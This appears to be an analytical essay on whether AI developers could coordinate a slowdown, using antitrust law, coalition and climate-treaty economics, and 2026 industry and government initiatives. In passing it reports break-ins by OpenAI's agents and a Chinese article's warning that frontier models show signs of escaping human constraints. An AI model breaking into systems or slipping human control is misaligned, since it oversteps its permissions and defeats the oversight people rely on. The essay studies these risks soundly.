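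- **Registered joint research.** Under a law of 1984 that Congress later extended to standard-setting bodies, groups that register with the government face a rule-of-reason test and ordinary damages instead of triple ones. This suits shared safety research. It generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members do in their own laboratories.
- **Government-sponsored agreements.** The Defense Production Act allows the government to organise voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Applying it to a slowdown would require an administration that wanted one, and President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

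Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. That is plausible for testing methods, incident reports and shared research. It is less plausible for an agreed limit on the speed of development, because the purpose of such a limit is to make products improve more slowly than they would under competition.

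Regular meetings, detailed information about rivals, and payments between members helped cartels last, but these features would also most alarm a competition authority. An outside inspector could reduce this conflict by telling each AI developer only whether the others had kept to the limit, without sharing their plans or research. Developers would learn what they need to know about cheating, but little that would help them fix prices or divide up customers. A fixed end date would also help, because a government that had approved a six-month limit could examine its effects before allowing another.

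## How many developers must join for an agreement to hold?

A developer may decline to join an agreement to slow down even if joining is legal. If its rivals sign, it gets much of the safety they create without slowing down itself. Cartel theory is mostly about whether members will keep their promises, whereas economists who study environmental treaties have concentrated on who will join, because no authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one. Such a treaty has to be a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of self-interest.

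### Better off outside

The usual test of whether such agreements hold comes from a model of price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and limit their output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A coalition is stable if it meets both conditions.

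In d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, firms outside a cartel always earn more than its members. They quote George Stigler's remark that firms offer the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation." But a member that leaves also pushes the price down, and in a small cartel this can cost it more than it gains by leaving. In their worked example, a cartel of three is the only stable size when the industry has at least four firms.

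*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) applied the same test to pollution and found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only some of the countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that treaties can do little good when many countries share the resource.

### Why the standard coalition stops at three

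Suppose there are N equal developers. Each chooses an amount of restraint, q, which lowers its own payoff by q²/2 and raises every developer's payoff, including its own, by bq. A developer acting alone does best by choosing q = b. If k developers form a coalition and maximize their combined payoff, each chooses q = kb, because its restraint benefits all k members. Developers outside the coalition still choose q = b.

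Measured in units of b², a member's payoff is N − k + k²/2 and an outsider's is N − k + k² − ½. When a member leaves, it cuts its restraint from kb to b, and each remaining member cuts its own from kb to (k − 1)b. The departing member gains if (k − 1)(k − 3) is above zero, which happens when the coalition has more than three members. N cancels out of the comparison, so the limit is three members whether there are five developers or fifty.

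| Members, out of five developers | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Each of the five gets 4.5 with no agreement and 12.5 if all five join. But full agreement requires each member to exercise five times the restraint it would choose alone. A member that leaves can drop back to that lower level, while the other four each still exercise four times the restraint they would choose alone. In a coalition of three, a member is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so some economists put the limit at two. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without extra incentives typically produce coalitions of two or three members, and never more than four when costs and benefits are quadratic.

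A coalition of k members adds k(k − 1)b to the restraint that developers would practise anyway, and a coalition of all N developers adds N(N − 1)b. A three-member coalition therefore achieves all the possible extra restraint when there are three developers, 30% when there are five, and about 7% when there are ten.

### When one exit ends the agreement

In the standard coalition model, members can adjust how much they restrain themselves, so when one leaves, the others continue with a little less restraint. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) considers parties that either restrain themselves fully or not at all. Suppose a developer loses 1 by restraining itself, and each restrained developer gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. Two members would each receive 0.8 and lose 1, so they wouldn't restrain themselves. Three would each receive 1.2, for a net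 gain of 0.2. If one of the three left, the other two would abandon restraint and the one that left would get nothing, so it stays. A fourth developer gets 1.2 without joining and would have a net gain of only 0.6 if it joined, so it stays out.

The stable coalition therefore has three members, which is also the participation threshold (the smallest number of developers that gain by restraining themselves together). In general, this number is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit that each restrained party gives every other. If the benefit is 0.11 instead of 0.4, the coalition needs ten members. But full cooperation among ten developers is then worth only 0.1 to each of them, compared with 3 when the benefit is 0.4. Barrett's gloomy conclusion is that large agreements hold when there is little to gain from them.

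The same formula applies to the earlier example, in which each developer gains 3 by speeding up. If each racer does a total harm of 4, split among all developers, a stable agreement needs four members out of five, or eight out of ten. If each racer instead does a fixed harm of 2 to every developer, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the other three out of five, or eight out of ten, have no reason to join. A low participation threshold therefore makes an agreement easy to start but can leave most of the danger in place.

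Barrett also finds that getting parties to join is harder than getting them to comply. The worst a signatory can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat that keeps it from leaving also keeps it from cheating. In the case with fixed costs, the stable coalition would be no larger even if every signatory could be trusted to comply.

These numbers are less certain than they look. If the cost curves have a different shape, large coalitions can be stable even when the gains are large. An experiment designed to match Barrett's assumptions gave only very limited support to the prediction that the number of cooperators doesn't depend on group size.

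### Agreements that start only when enough have signed

Arms-control and other treaties often state how many parties must ratify them before they bind anyone. In the standard case with five developers, each developer's payoff is 12.5 inside the agreement and 16.5 outside it. A clause requiring all five signatures lowers the payoff for refusing to 4.5, because a single refusal then means there is no agreement.

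This clause has the same weakness as the earlier agreement that bound nobody until all had signed. If one developer refuses to sign, the other four do better by carrying on without it (9.0 each) than by giving up (4.5 each). A clause requiring four signatures would secure 60% of the extra restraint, but the developer left outside would get 16.5 and each member 9.0, so each would prefer to be the one outside. Barrett describes the decision to join as a game of chicken for this reason.

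In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model countries that choose a minimum participation clause before deciding whether to join. The countries choose a binding clause, which sustains a coalition of some of them. This helps explain why governments that know they are tempted to free-ride agree to constrain themselves. But real treaties usually end up with more parties than the minimum. Barrett takes this as a sign that most clauses serve more to coordinate countries that are willing to join if others do than to deter free-riders.

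Whether a coalition holds depends heavily on what each member expects to happen if it leaves. The standard test assumes that the others stay. But if a developer leaving a coalition of five expects a second to follow, because four isn't stable either, it expects to end up outside a coalition of three. Its payoff there would be 10.5, less than the 12.5 it had as a member, so it does better to stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe models with this kind of foresight, in which larger coalitions can survive. With ten developers, the same reasoning supports a coalition of up to eight. However, developers must believe that one departure would set off others and that the departures would then stop at a predictable point, which is a lot to expect in an industry where nobody has tried such an agreement.

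### Paying others to join

Members can also pay outsiders to join. When three of the five developers have signed, each member gets 6.5 and each outsider gets 10.5. A fourth member would raise every member's payoff to 9.0, so the newcomer needs at least 1.5 to join. If the first three pay 0.5 each, they keep 8.5, which is still better than 6.5. They can also bring in the fifth developer and still gain. Either newcomer could get 16.5 by staying out while the other four signed, and if payments bring both up to that amount, the original three keep about 9.8 each.

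But once the newcomers had joined, any of the three founders could do better by leaving. In a coalition of four, a founder would get 10.5 by leaving and 8.5 by staying. The scheme therefore works only if the founders can bind themselves to stay. Carraro and Siniscalco also conclude that payments financed from the gains of cooperation can enlarge a coalition, possibly to include everyone, but only with some form of commitment.

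In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) warns that payments can also break up a coalition. Suppose three countries gain 300 from an agreement, and a majority can decide how to divide it. If they start with 100 each, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third then has an incentive to offer one of them a better deal, and a majority can overturn any division in this way. Nordhaus partly blames this kind of bargaining for the troubles of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that gave each rich country its own emissions target. He prefers a single carbon price for all. AI developers could haggle in the same way if they negotiated separate limits on chips or training runs. A common rule would leave them less to bargain over, though it might burden some developers much more than others.

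### Penalties for staying out

Larger groups need harsher penalties to hold together. In the standard case, a developer gains 4 by leaving the full agreement of five (16.5 minus 12.5), so a penalty of more than 4 on any developer outside the agreement would keep all five in. With ten developers, the penalty would have to exceed 31.5. That is nearly two-thirds of what each member gets from the full agreement, compared with about a third when there are five.

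The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. Nearly every country joined. If losing the trade costs a country more than it saves by free-riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The Kyoto Protocol had no such penalty. But ozone was also an easier problem. Barrett argues that a ban was worth so much relative to its cost that each industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries, with the help of payments, and stop production from moving to countries outside it.

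Nordhaus proposes a "climate club" whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In a model of 15 countries and regions, a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it were the only non-member. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, its failure to join would do about $16 billion of damage to others. Low tariffs produce high participation if the agreed price is at most about $50 a ton. Without tariffs, only coalitions of two or three countries are stable.

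Unlike a return to racing, the tariff doesn't hurt the countries that impose it, and even benefits them slightly. It also helps that the penalty doesn't involve emissions, so a country can lose access to a market without anyone emitting more carbon.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) describes an arrangement that reduces the need for wide agreement. A small first tier of countries sets its own carbon price, and every other country must charge a fixed fraction of that price or pay tariffs. First-tier members set a higher price than they otherwise would, because raising it also raises the price other countries must charge to avoid tariffs. In the model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. An AI version might let developers who are behind advance faster than the leaders,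 but only by a set margin.

A charge for leaving would need to be only 1.5 to hold four of the five developers together, and 4 to hold all five, but a developer that never joins doesn't pay it. The charge may deter some developers from signing if they can foresee it. Grabisch and colleagues find in their own example that an exit cost can enlarge the stable coalition.

### Unequal parties

All these cases assume equal parties. Nordhaus gives a formula for unequal parties acting without an agreement. If each suffers harm in proportion to its size, their average restraint, as a fraction of the restraint under full cooperation, equals the sum of the squares of their shares of the total. This sum is the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration. Five equal developers would practise 20% of the restraint they would under full cooperation. One developer with 60% of the industry and four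 with 10% each would practise 40%, because the largest bears most of the harm it causes.

In cartels, by contrast, the largest member is often the hardest to keep in the agreement, because it has the least to fear from retaliation. Which effect is stronger in AI depends on whether the harm is mainly loss of life or lost profit, since only lost profit grows with a company's size.

Inequality may also lengthen the list of signatories without adding much restraint. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, whose work Grabisch and colleagues review, found that large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Those countries cut their emissions only slightly. But *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies treaty theory to space debris, cites results by Barrett and McGinty in which differences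 in costs and benefits allow larger and more useful coalitions. Since inequality can have either effect in theory, the number of companies that sign an AI agreement is a poor guide to its value unless one also knows what each gave up.

### A danger point nobody can locate

In the models so far, each increase in restraint adds some safety. Some dangers instead begin at a threshold, and fear of crossing it can keep a group cooperating if everyone knows where it is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students each proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution,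 neither of which was binding.

If everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who holds back one of the expensive ones saves €0.95 but loses €15 because the group falls short of 150 chips. Eight of ten groups reached 150, and the other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

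Groups did much worse when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Twenty groups played under this condition, and half of them were also unsure of the size of the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it, and none did. Where only the number of chips needed was uncertain, students pledged slightly more than when the number was known (15.8 chips on average instead of 14.7) but bought about half as many.

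Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gets back €0.20 for each €1 spent. The ten students together get €2, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is R chips wide, each chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/R. Including the €0.05, buying a chip is worthwhile only if R is at most about 15.8.

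*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this dividing line with ten groups at each of five levels of uncertainty.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid disaster, out of ten | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
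| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, while every group in the third row suffered it. A modest change in what people knew was enough to destroy cooperation, and it also changed the extent to which they kept their promises.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that even when countries know the danger point, treaties usually fail if avoiding the catastrophe is worth only a little more than it costs. A review of experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that groups facing an uncertain danger point still cooperate more than groups facing none.

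### Treaties without a race

In the standard treaty model, outsiders do the same thing whatever the coalition does. In AI, they might speed up when the members slow down, because they then have a better chance of winning. Take five developers in the all-or-nothing case, where each member's restraint has a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 0.4 to every developer, and suppose that outsiders undo half of the members' restraint. Four members would then each receive 0.8 at a cost of 1, so the agreement is worthwhile only if all five join. The full agreement gives each developer a net benefit of 1 and is stable, since any departure would end it. Outsiders that respond this way raise the participation threshold from three to five, so any one developer can prevent the agreement. In Gan's model of AI labs, however, rivals sometimes slow down too.

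A developer that leaves an AI agreement might win the race before the others can react, whereas a country that leaves a pollution treaty saves money. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares possible agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. By this measure, an agreement that only verifies what states do with their chips can look fragile, because a state could suddenly break it with its chips ready to use. The paper also notes that an agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, since a defector then has more safety to lose.

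Outsiders can also catch up. MIRI, a research institute that proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects researchers to move to countries outside the agreement and companies there to undercut those inside. Members must monitor even harmless outsiders, and the cost of doing so is highest at the start, when there are few members to share it. This could deter small countries from joining early.

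MIRI proposes controlling chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Members could refuse to supply outsiders, ban imports of their AI services and offer those that join supervised access to computing power. A state that leaves would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. The proposal would start with transparency measures and build up to the full agreement. MIRI's estimate of how well this would work assumes that both the United States and China join.

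As a penalty, denying chips has an advantage over a tariff because it also slows the outsider down, but the seller loses the sale. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that American export controls have significantly slowed China's chipmaking. Yet in December 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that denying chips will become less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. It suggests that democracies make access to their markets depend on verified safety, which is close to a climate club. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that if breaking the rules leaves developers worse off than following them, careful developers gain a competitive advantage.

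A penalty gives an outsider a reason to join an agreement only if joining would end the penalty. Nordhaus's tariff ends when a country signs. Dario Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the plan treats universal participation as a distant hope. Export controls of that kind may delay China's developers but give them no reason to hold back.

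Nobody knows where the danger point for AI is. Suppose all developers but one stop at a level everyone considers safe. If going a month further would gain the last developer 3% of what it would lose in a catastrophe, the dividing line in the experiments implies that it will stop too only if the danger point is known to within about 33 months of progress. If a month is worth 10%, the danger point must be known to within ten months. Developers who would lose a great deal in a catastrophe could therefore cooperate under much more uncertainty than the students could, unless they also value a short lead very highly.

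Better tests of AI models could narrow the range. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of a climate tipping point may be wrong or come too late to act on, and tests of AI could fail in the same ways. Developers could instead agree on an artificial limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run, so that everyone would know exactly where the line was. But a developer that crossed it slightly would not necessarily suffer serious harm, so the members would have to impose a penalty themselves.

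## Which developers would an agreement have to include?

An AI agreement could work without some developers but not others, although most treaty models treat the parties as interchangeable. The agreement fails if a developer outside it can reach the frontier while the members hold back. An outsider's ability to do this depends on how far behind it is, how many chips it can get, and how well it can use the members' slowdown to catch up.

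### Who could catch up in time?

An outsider's lag is the number of months the leader would need, at its pre-agreement speed, to cover the gap between them. Let v be the outsider's speed and m the members' speed under the agreement, both as fractions of the leader's pre-agreement speed. If v is greater than m, the outsider catches up after lag/(v − m) months. The four outsiders below are hypothetical.

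| Outsider | Lag | v | Draws level if members pause | Draws level if members halve their speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 2 months | 1 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Distant rival | 7 months | 1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Distant rival short of chips | 7 months | 0.6 | 12 months | 70 months |
| Late starter with more chips than the leader | 12 months | 1.5 | 8 months | 12 months |

A three-month pause would need only the close rival to join, while a year-long pause would need all four. If the members instead slowed to half speed for a year, the rival short of chips would gain little more than a month on them. A mild slowdown can therefore work with fewer members than a long pause, though it gives safety research less chance to catch up.

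Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have rarely led one another by more than three months, so even a short agreement needs all three. xAI and Meta are further behind, but they can afford many chips and could hire researchers who wanted to keep working during a pause. That makes them more like the late starter, so a longer agreement would need them too. The Chinese developers' position depends on their chip supply. American export controls lower v, so for as long as the controls work, they can partly substitute for Chinese participation.

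A developer outside the agreement that publishes its model weights matters more than its rank suggests, because other lagging developers can build on its models. Leaving it out may have the same effect as leaving out several developers.

### What developers signed or proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic made its conditional offer to slow down, and Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and chip export controls were not enough. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July.

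In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took up the letter's phrase and gave two reasons for urgency: AI's growing role in its own development and the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Amodei proposes that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

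Eleven weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law and described what Anthropic had already begun to do voluntarily. Two joint texts had come out in between, one from the White House and one from Paris.

| Date | Demand | Signatories or supporters | Notable absentees | Limit on speed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so | Anthropic | All other developers | Yes, but only if others act | None |
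| 28 July | US government help with tools to pace automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The companies themselves | No, only the means to set one | None |
| 12 September | Embedded evaluators, limits agreed among democracies, talks with authoritarian states | Amodei, with support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Zuckerberg, Chinese developers | Proposed | Evaluators at Anthropic; the rest needs other companies and governments |
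| 29 September | White House Accord: internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese and European developers | No | None; "morally binding" |
| 9 November | Paris Call: common evaluations, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and others, with six governments at first | Google, Meta, xAI, the United States, China | No | National authorities, where they have set standards |
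| 30 November | A law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Anthropic, which adopts a shorter wait | All other developers, as parties | Yes | Government, if the law passes |

### Did wider membership bring weaker terms?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence included the three leading American developers plus Meta and xAI, which is nearly the membership that a slowdown among American companies would need. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the whole process. None of these controls affects how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's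 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The largest group, OpenAI and more than 130 other companies, asked for the least restraint. They called for a coordinated response to security threats from AI, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. This would mean preparing for attacks, which most companies would want to do anyway.

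The pattern matches Barrett's prediction that large agreements hold when they require little, but six overlapping initiatives aren't enough to establish it. The administration that hosted the Accord also had its own reasons for leaving out a speed limit. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Eleven days before the signing, customers had sued four AI companies over an alleged pact to slow down, and three or four firms in that position would be very unlikely to put a speed limit in a joint document.

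The Paris Call is a partial exception, because its terms were weak and several of the most important developers stayed away. Signatories promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down, even during training. But they support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They agree to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which adds little in countries that have none. The French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

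Even the list of members is unsettled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and says the text remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian version doesn't, but none of the three explains who would verify what.

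Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that about 50 people took part in the Paris talks, in person or online. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta may have found it harder to refuse the US president than the French one. If so, the choice of host can matter as much as the terms, and a government that wanted to limit the pace of AI development might get more companies to sign than the record of 2026 suggests.

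### What each company is waiting for

Anthropic's conditions have loosened since June. In September it accepted outside evaluators without waiting for others, but still left limits on speed to an agreement among companies, with government help. By the end of November it had delayed a model, set itself a waiting period and asked others to follow. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on Anthropic's own judgement, not on what its rivals do, so no agreement could trigger it.

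Other companies' conditions are less clear. Altman was willing to start without an antitrust exemption, while Musk and Hassabis tied their support to different forms of outside review. Zuckerberg wants each company to set its own pace, and he could sign the Accord because it doesn't limit pace. His signature is therefore very weak evidence of whether Meta would join a slowdown.

Companies that are all willing to slow down may still not do so if each is waiting for a slightly different assurance. Embedded evaluators address the condition that Anthropic set in June, since they can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its word, but they don't help if a company is waiting for a law or for an assurance about China.

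Amodei argues that good practice can spread without an agreement. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an interested party's recollection, but the example of outside evaluators gives it some support. Anthropic committed to using them on 12 September, and seventeen days later the Accord called for outside auditors or evaluators. The idea spread in a weaker form, since the Accord didn't ask that they have access like an employee's.

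Slowing down is less likely to spread this way, because a rival that copies a delay gives up ground it could have gained, whereas copying a safety practice makes it more attractive to recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that a company staying in front to set an example pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up, and that a company can set an example from behind, though with less influence.

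### Has anyone slowed down?

Of these six initiatives, only Anthropic's includes a delay with dates. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that it would extend the delay if its safeguards weren't good enough by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

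Six weeks is about half of the longest lead that any top American developer has held recently, so the delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position, though perhaps less than it appears. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers only pretraining, not the rest of the company's research and development. Staff can keep improving existing models and preparing the next run, and a run that starts late on more chips might finish on time. A fair test would compare the eventual release date with the company's plans from before the delay. Outsiders haven't seen those plans, but embedded evaluators could.

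Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months and made no progress during the wait, the law would cut its pace by a quarter to a third, and Anthropic's rule would cut it by about 7%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models would keep working.

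Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it. One morning's trading is weak evidence. If the rise reflected the news, restraint may cost a listed company less than race models assume, but it would also be less clear that the delay counts as restraint.

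Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. OpenAI, like the other leaders who welcomed the September essay, kept releasing stronger models through the autumn. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described their agreement as rare but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration.

### Do these plans protect the companies that are ahead?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. That could happen here if compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $500 million would spend 10%. A rule that slows everyone equally could also serve the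 leading companies, because it preserves whatever lead existed when it began. Amodei presents this as an advantage in his September essay, saying that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was not concerned enough to delay that sale, which went ahead in November. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

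Sacks's charge is a reason to reject new rules, whereas Karpf wants government to have more power over the companies. Hanley and Rao oppose an antitrust exemption but suggest how companies could hold safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Someone who fears capture can therefore still favour a binding limit, so long as the companies don't write it.

The charge also fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits of every developer would burden small ones most, while a wait that applies only to much stronger models would burden the leaders and let laggards gain ground. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that federal law should be a floor that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. None of this proves good motives, but a rule's effect depends on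 its terms. If exempting smaller developers and having someone independent write the rule removed the advantage to incumbents, the motives of the company that proposed it would matter much less.

### Is China the decisive outsider?

No Chinese developer signed the Accord or appears on either list for the Paris Call. Chinese developers lag by an average of seven months, so they could take the lead during a long pause that left them out. American companies and officials also cite China as a reason not to slow down, which gives it some influence over an agreement even while it is behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), otherwise a critic of Amodei, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

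China's official language on AI risk changed during the autumn. In September, Chinese authorities dismissed the American warnings. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), from the news site ifeng, reported that on 3 November China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

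These statements make it less plausible that Beijing sees no danger, but neither is an offer to slow down. Safety standards can coexist with a national effort to catch up, much as the Accord coexists with racing in the United States. There has been more progress on small practical steps. In his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help each side learn of accidents, but not of secret training runs.

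In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the China objection by saying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. The main one is tighter chip controls, and Amodei supports three bills on them. The lowest estimate of the Chinese lag is about four months, which is longer than the proposed wait, but the wait would recur with each much stronger model. If each wait delayed American developers by its full length and Chinese developers advanced at the Americans' former pace, the third or fourth wait would use up a seven-month lead. With 14-day waits, that would take fifteen rounds.

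Bauschard doubts that losing the lead would be as dangerous as Amodei assumes. A small advantage in AI models doesn't automatically lead to military domination, because military power also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and much else. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it. A government persuaded by this would put a higher value on a rival winning the race safely, so it would need less from China before letting its own companies slow down.

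How far American developers could go alone depends on how much time they want to gain. In his September essay, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If those levels are a year away at the pace before the slowdown, halving that pace would add one year, and the slowdown would last two. Chinese developers moving at the Americans' original pace would catch up after 14 months. Recent gains on Epoch AI's index suggest, very roughly, that they move at 0.6 to 0.8 of that pace. At 0.8 they would catch up after about 23 months, just before the slowdown ended, and at 0.6 they would still be more than four months behind when it ended. A few American firms could therefore start without China, and chip controls might let them finish without it. Gaining two extra years at half pace would require a four-year slowdown, and the Americans would still be ahead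 at the end only if the slower estimate of Chinese progress were right.

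## Is arms control easier between two powers than among several?

An AI agreement that leaves China out could fail if Chinese developers catch up while it lasts. Nuclear arms control had a similar problem. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed on limits to their nuclear arsenals, but China did not take part. China then began a large build-up, and by early 2026 the last of those limits had expired.

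Arms control is any agreement between potential enemies to limit their weapons or how they use them. Such agreements are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

### Agreements between two powers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced their first agreements in 1972. One of them froze the number of long-range missile launchers, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The Americans could accept the smaller number because they had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The freeze didn't cover warheads, so both sides kept adding them. SALT II set equal ceilings in 1979, and although the US Senate never approved it, both countries largely kept to it until 1986.

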